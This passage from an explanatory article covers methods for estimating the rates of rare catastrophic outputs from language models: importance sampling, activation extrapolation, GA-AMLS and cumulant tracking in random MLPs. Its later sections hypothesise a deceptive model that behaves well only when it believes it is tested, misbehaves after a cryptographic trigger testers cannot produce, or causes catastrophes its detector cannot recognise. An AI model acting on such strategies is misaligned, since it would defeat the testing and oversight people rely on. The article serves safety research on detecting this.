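(1/100)^20 = 10^-40

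Nobody could measure such a rate by sampling, but measuring how often each feature is active takes only a few thousand inputs.

As with aircraft parts and safety filters, a common cause can make the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in a trillion is a request for a doomsday device, and it activates all 20 features together. The true rate is then at least 10^-12, which is 10^28 times the estimate of 10^-40. The model would appear to be well within a budget of 10^-16 per interaction when its true rate is at least 10,000 times that budget.

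Each feature would still be active on about 1% of inputs, and the correlation between any two would be only about 10^-10, far too small to detect in a realistic sample. To get the right answer, researchers would have to discover that one kind of request drives all 20 features.

Layer-by-layer estimation is poorly suited to computing the failure rate because it discards information about how the model computed each activation. The Center gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but if the function is too complicated to analyze, the method treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. The Center considers this flaw fundamental and thinks a better method would have to model all the layers together.

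### A test on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two methods that use a model's activations against two kinds of importance sampling. They tested the methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The models always chose their most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Each input was a random sequence of tokens drawn from one of eight distributions, such as English words, hexadecimal characters, or capital letters after the words "He screamed".

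The event to predict was the model producing one particular token next. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion inputs from each mix through each model, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so the chance that direct sampling produces a one-in-10-million event even once is 0.7%.

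| Method | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | Importance sampling | Favors input tokens that make the target more likely, treating each position separately |
| MHIS | Importance sampling | Changes one input token at a time, moving toward inputs that favor the target |
| QLD | Activation extrapolation | Splits recorded activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs |
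| GLD | Activation extrapolation | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score |

QLD splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines them, so 65,536 activations can yield 4.3 billion combinations, enough to include events that never occurred in the original runs. It treats the two parts as independent but guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

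Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. ITGIS was better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate therefore amounts to training it on failures already found. Training it to lower an estimate based on activations might reduce failures that nobody has found.

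A probability can also be easy to estimate when finding an example is impractical. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen result, but if the function behaves randomly, the probability of that result is 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

### Which estimate is best?

The ranking of these methods depends partly on the penalty for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton used a measure that penalizes underestimates heavily and gives an infinite penalty for zero, which some methods often returned. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer couldn't make this adjustment for a real catastrophe, because it wouldn't know the true probability.

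Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a measure that needs no such adjustment. If *q* is the true probability and *p* is the estimate, the penalty is

∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when *p* is zero. Multiplying by *q*^(α − 2) then gives a tenfold error about the same penalty for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-a-million event. The setting α controls whether overestimates or underestimates receive the larger penalty. If ε is ignored, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate receive the same penalty when α is 1.5. When α is 2, which gives Wu and Hilton's measure, the penalty for the underestimate is 4.8 times as large.

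Parulekar and Liu also built a new estimator, GA-AMLS. Like RARETRAP, it reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, but it works with activations instead of prompts:

1. Fit a distribution to the model's final activations and draw simulated activations from it.
2. Score each one by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
3. Discard the lowest-scoring activations, copy the others, and vary the copies without letting them fall below the cutoff.
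4. Repeat until the target token is the top choice, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

When scoring on Wu and Hilton's benchmark penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When scoring penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate. ITGIS and MHIS, which did best in 2024, often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

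A method isn't useful just because it tends to overestimate. One that gave an estimate of one in 1,000 for every token would almost never underestimate, but its estimates would be the same for a safe model and a dangerous one.

The true probabilities in the benchmark are uncertain. A one-in-a-billion token should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. The estimators' errors were much larger, with a spread across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten. GA-AMLS can also produce activations that no real text would cause. Parulekar and Liu describe it as a diagnostic tool and say it can't certify that a model is safe.

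### Competing with random sampling

After the 2024 experiment, the Alignment Research Center's team turned to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the new goal, which is to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing.

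The Center conjectures that this is possible for any network, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. It calls this conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. An algorithm would read the explanation, which could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

For example, the explanation might show that the detector fires only when several independent conditions all hold, as with the 20 features.

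The Center wants these estimates to be *mechanistic*, meaning that they never assume a model behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. It wants to avoid that assumption because a deceptive model might behave well in every test. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 test inputs. Random sampling would suggest that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 results but change its prediction for other inputs only if the network's structure provided a reason to.

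In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved the goal for one kind of network, an untrained multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights and random Gaussian inputs. (Gabriel Wu, who worked with Hilton in 2024, is a different person.) An MLP is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

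Wu and colleagues extend the Gaussian approach by tracking more *cumulants*. The first two kinds are means and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian, such as the lopsidedness that ReLU creates. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the method takes less computation than random sampling once the layers are wide enough. Their experiments included ReLU networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

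With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. For eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the code often takes longer to run than sampling does, because the researchers hadn't seriously optimized it.

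The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron would exceed a threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 random samples. For probabilities around one in 570,000, the error was under 30%. Direct sampling with that budget would have about a 1% chance of producing even one such event. The method continued to beat the alternatives until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

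They also used the method to train a small network to imitate another one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. If the method worked for large models, a developer could train one to avoid a dangerous event that had never occurred during training.

The method relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants that the method ignores can become important. The Alignment Research Center hopes to give the algorithm advice about which ones to track and to update that advice after every training step. It compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects following a network through training to be much harder. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained.

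### Would deception raise the estimated rate?

The Center wants these estimates mainly because a model might behave well only because it thinks someone is testing it. The Center argues that such a model, however good it is at recognizing tests, will probably sometimes mistake one for a real opportunity and act catastrophically. Its failure rate on test inputs would then be higher than a harmless model's, even if it was still far too low for a red team to notice.

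Suppose the deceptive model makes this mistake once in a trillion test inputs. A red team that tried a billion inputs would have a 0.1% chance of catching it. A harmless model would produce a catastrophic plan only by accident, perhaps once in 10^40 inputs, because such a plan requires many specific steps. Even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a billion could be enough to tell the two models apart.

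Today's models make such mistakes. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 mistook up to about 1% of records from conventional tests for real use. But it was only labeling records, and a model that planned to seize power might need much stronger evidence before acting.

The argument also needs a working detector. The Alignment Research Center would build one from a weaker but trusted model and give it advantages, such as more time, the ability to question the stronger model, and permission to run experiments. The detector could miss most catastrophes and still be useful. If it recognized one in 1,000, the deceptive model's estimated rate in the example would fall to 10^-15, still far above 10^-40. But if the stronger model could identify a kind of catastrophe that the detector would never recognize, it could cause that kind, and its estimated rate would look the same as a harmless model's.

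False alarms could hide the difference too, as they do when graders look for rare failures. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless action in ten billion, both models would have an estimated rate of about 10^-10, and none of the methods above is accurate enough to tell the two apart.

The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that a model chose because they would look harmless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of the Center's researchers, says nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture. Work on it is mostly on hold.

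### Do the test inputs cover the danger?

A deceptive model might misbehave only after seeing a signal that testers can't produce. In the Alignment Research Center's example, the signal is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts someone will solve in the future. If the solution is a particular 100-digit number, it will appear only about once in 10^100 inputs drawn from a distribution that includes random 100-digit numbers. That is far below the harmless model's accident rate of 10^-40, so the estimated rate would not look alarming. Yet the model would misbehave the first time it saw the solution in real use.

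Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive after release. This would require a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a harmless model couldn't trigger the detector by accident on strange inputs. The estimate would serve as a warning sign that a model was deceptive. Even if correct, it would not be the failure rate in actual use, because real users send a different mix of inputs, so it couldn't be compared directly with a failure budget.

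To estimate the rate in actual use, the Alignment Research Center would need a mathematical description of what users send, which it could fit to a sample of real conversations. It could then calculate the model's behavior over that description. The researcher who wrote the Center's 2026 account thinks learning about users from samples is safe, because training may have shaped a model to fool its testers, but nothing has shaped the outside world in that way. This argument is more convincing for ordinary users than for attackers, who look for inputs that nobody has tested. The researcher says the Center has spent very little time on the problem.

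### Can the analysis find the dangerous structure?

No efficient method is likely to accurately estimate the failure rate of every possible network, because the general problem is at least as hard as problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The Alignment Research Center has the less ambitious goal of detecting when a model would deliberately cause a catastrophe. It argues that training put any such tendency into the model, so an analysis with the same information as the training process should be able to find it.

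Analyzing only the finished model might not be enough to compute the failure rate. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does with each input. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing them would reveal no more than testing the model. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. It hopes this would take about as much computing as the training itself.

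It is still unclear how to do this. According to the 2026 account, the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. It says that solving some simple examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### How far away are frontier models?

| Study | Networks | Event | Rarest events tested |
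|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Trained language models with one to four layers | One token is the top choice | About 10^-9 |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same models | The same event | About 10^-9 |
| Wu and colleagues | Random networks with four hidden layers | An output exceeds a threshold | Useful to about 2 × 10^-8 |

None of these studies estimated how often a chatbot gives lethal advice or an agent destroys data. The random networks with four hidden layers have about 330,000 weights, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions. The trained models were larger, but the only event studied was the choice of a single token, and a developer could easily block that token with a filter. Even the rarest of these events was ten million times as likely as a budget of 10^-16 allows.

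The Alignment Research Center says it is a long way from training frontier models using mechanistic estimates. It is still improving its methods for random networks and has launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to find better methods.

Longer outputs are another obstacle. A language model runs the same weights for every token it writes, and each token affects the next. In its 2025 post, the Alignment Research Center said it expected networks that reuse their weights like this to be much harder to analyze than MLPs, even when the weights are random. An agent that writes a million tokens during a task reuses its weights a million times, and its actions also change the files and web pages it reads next.
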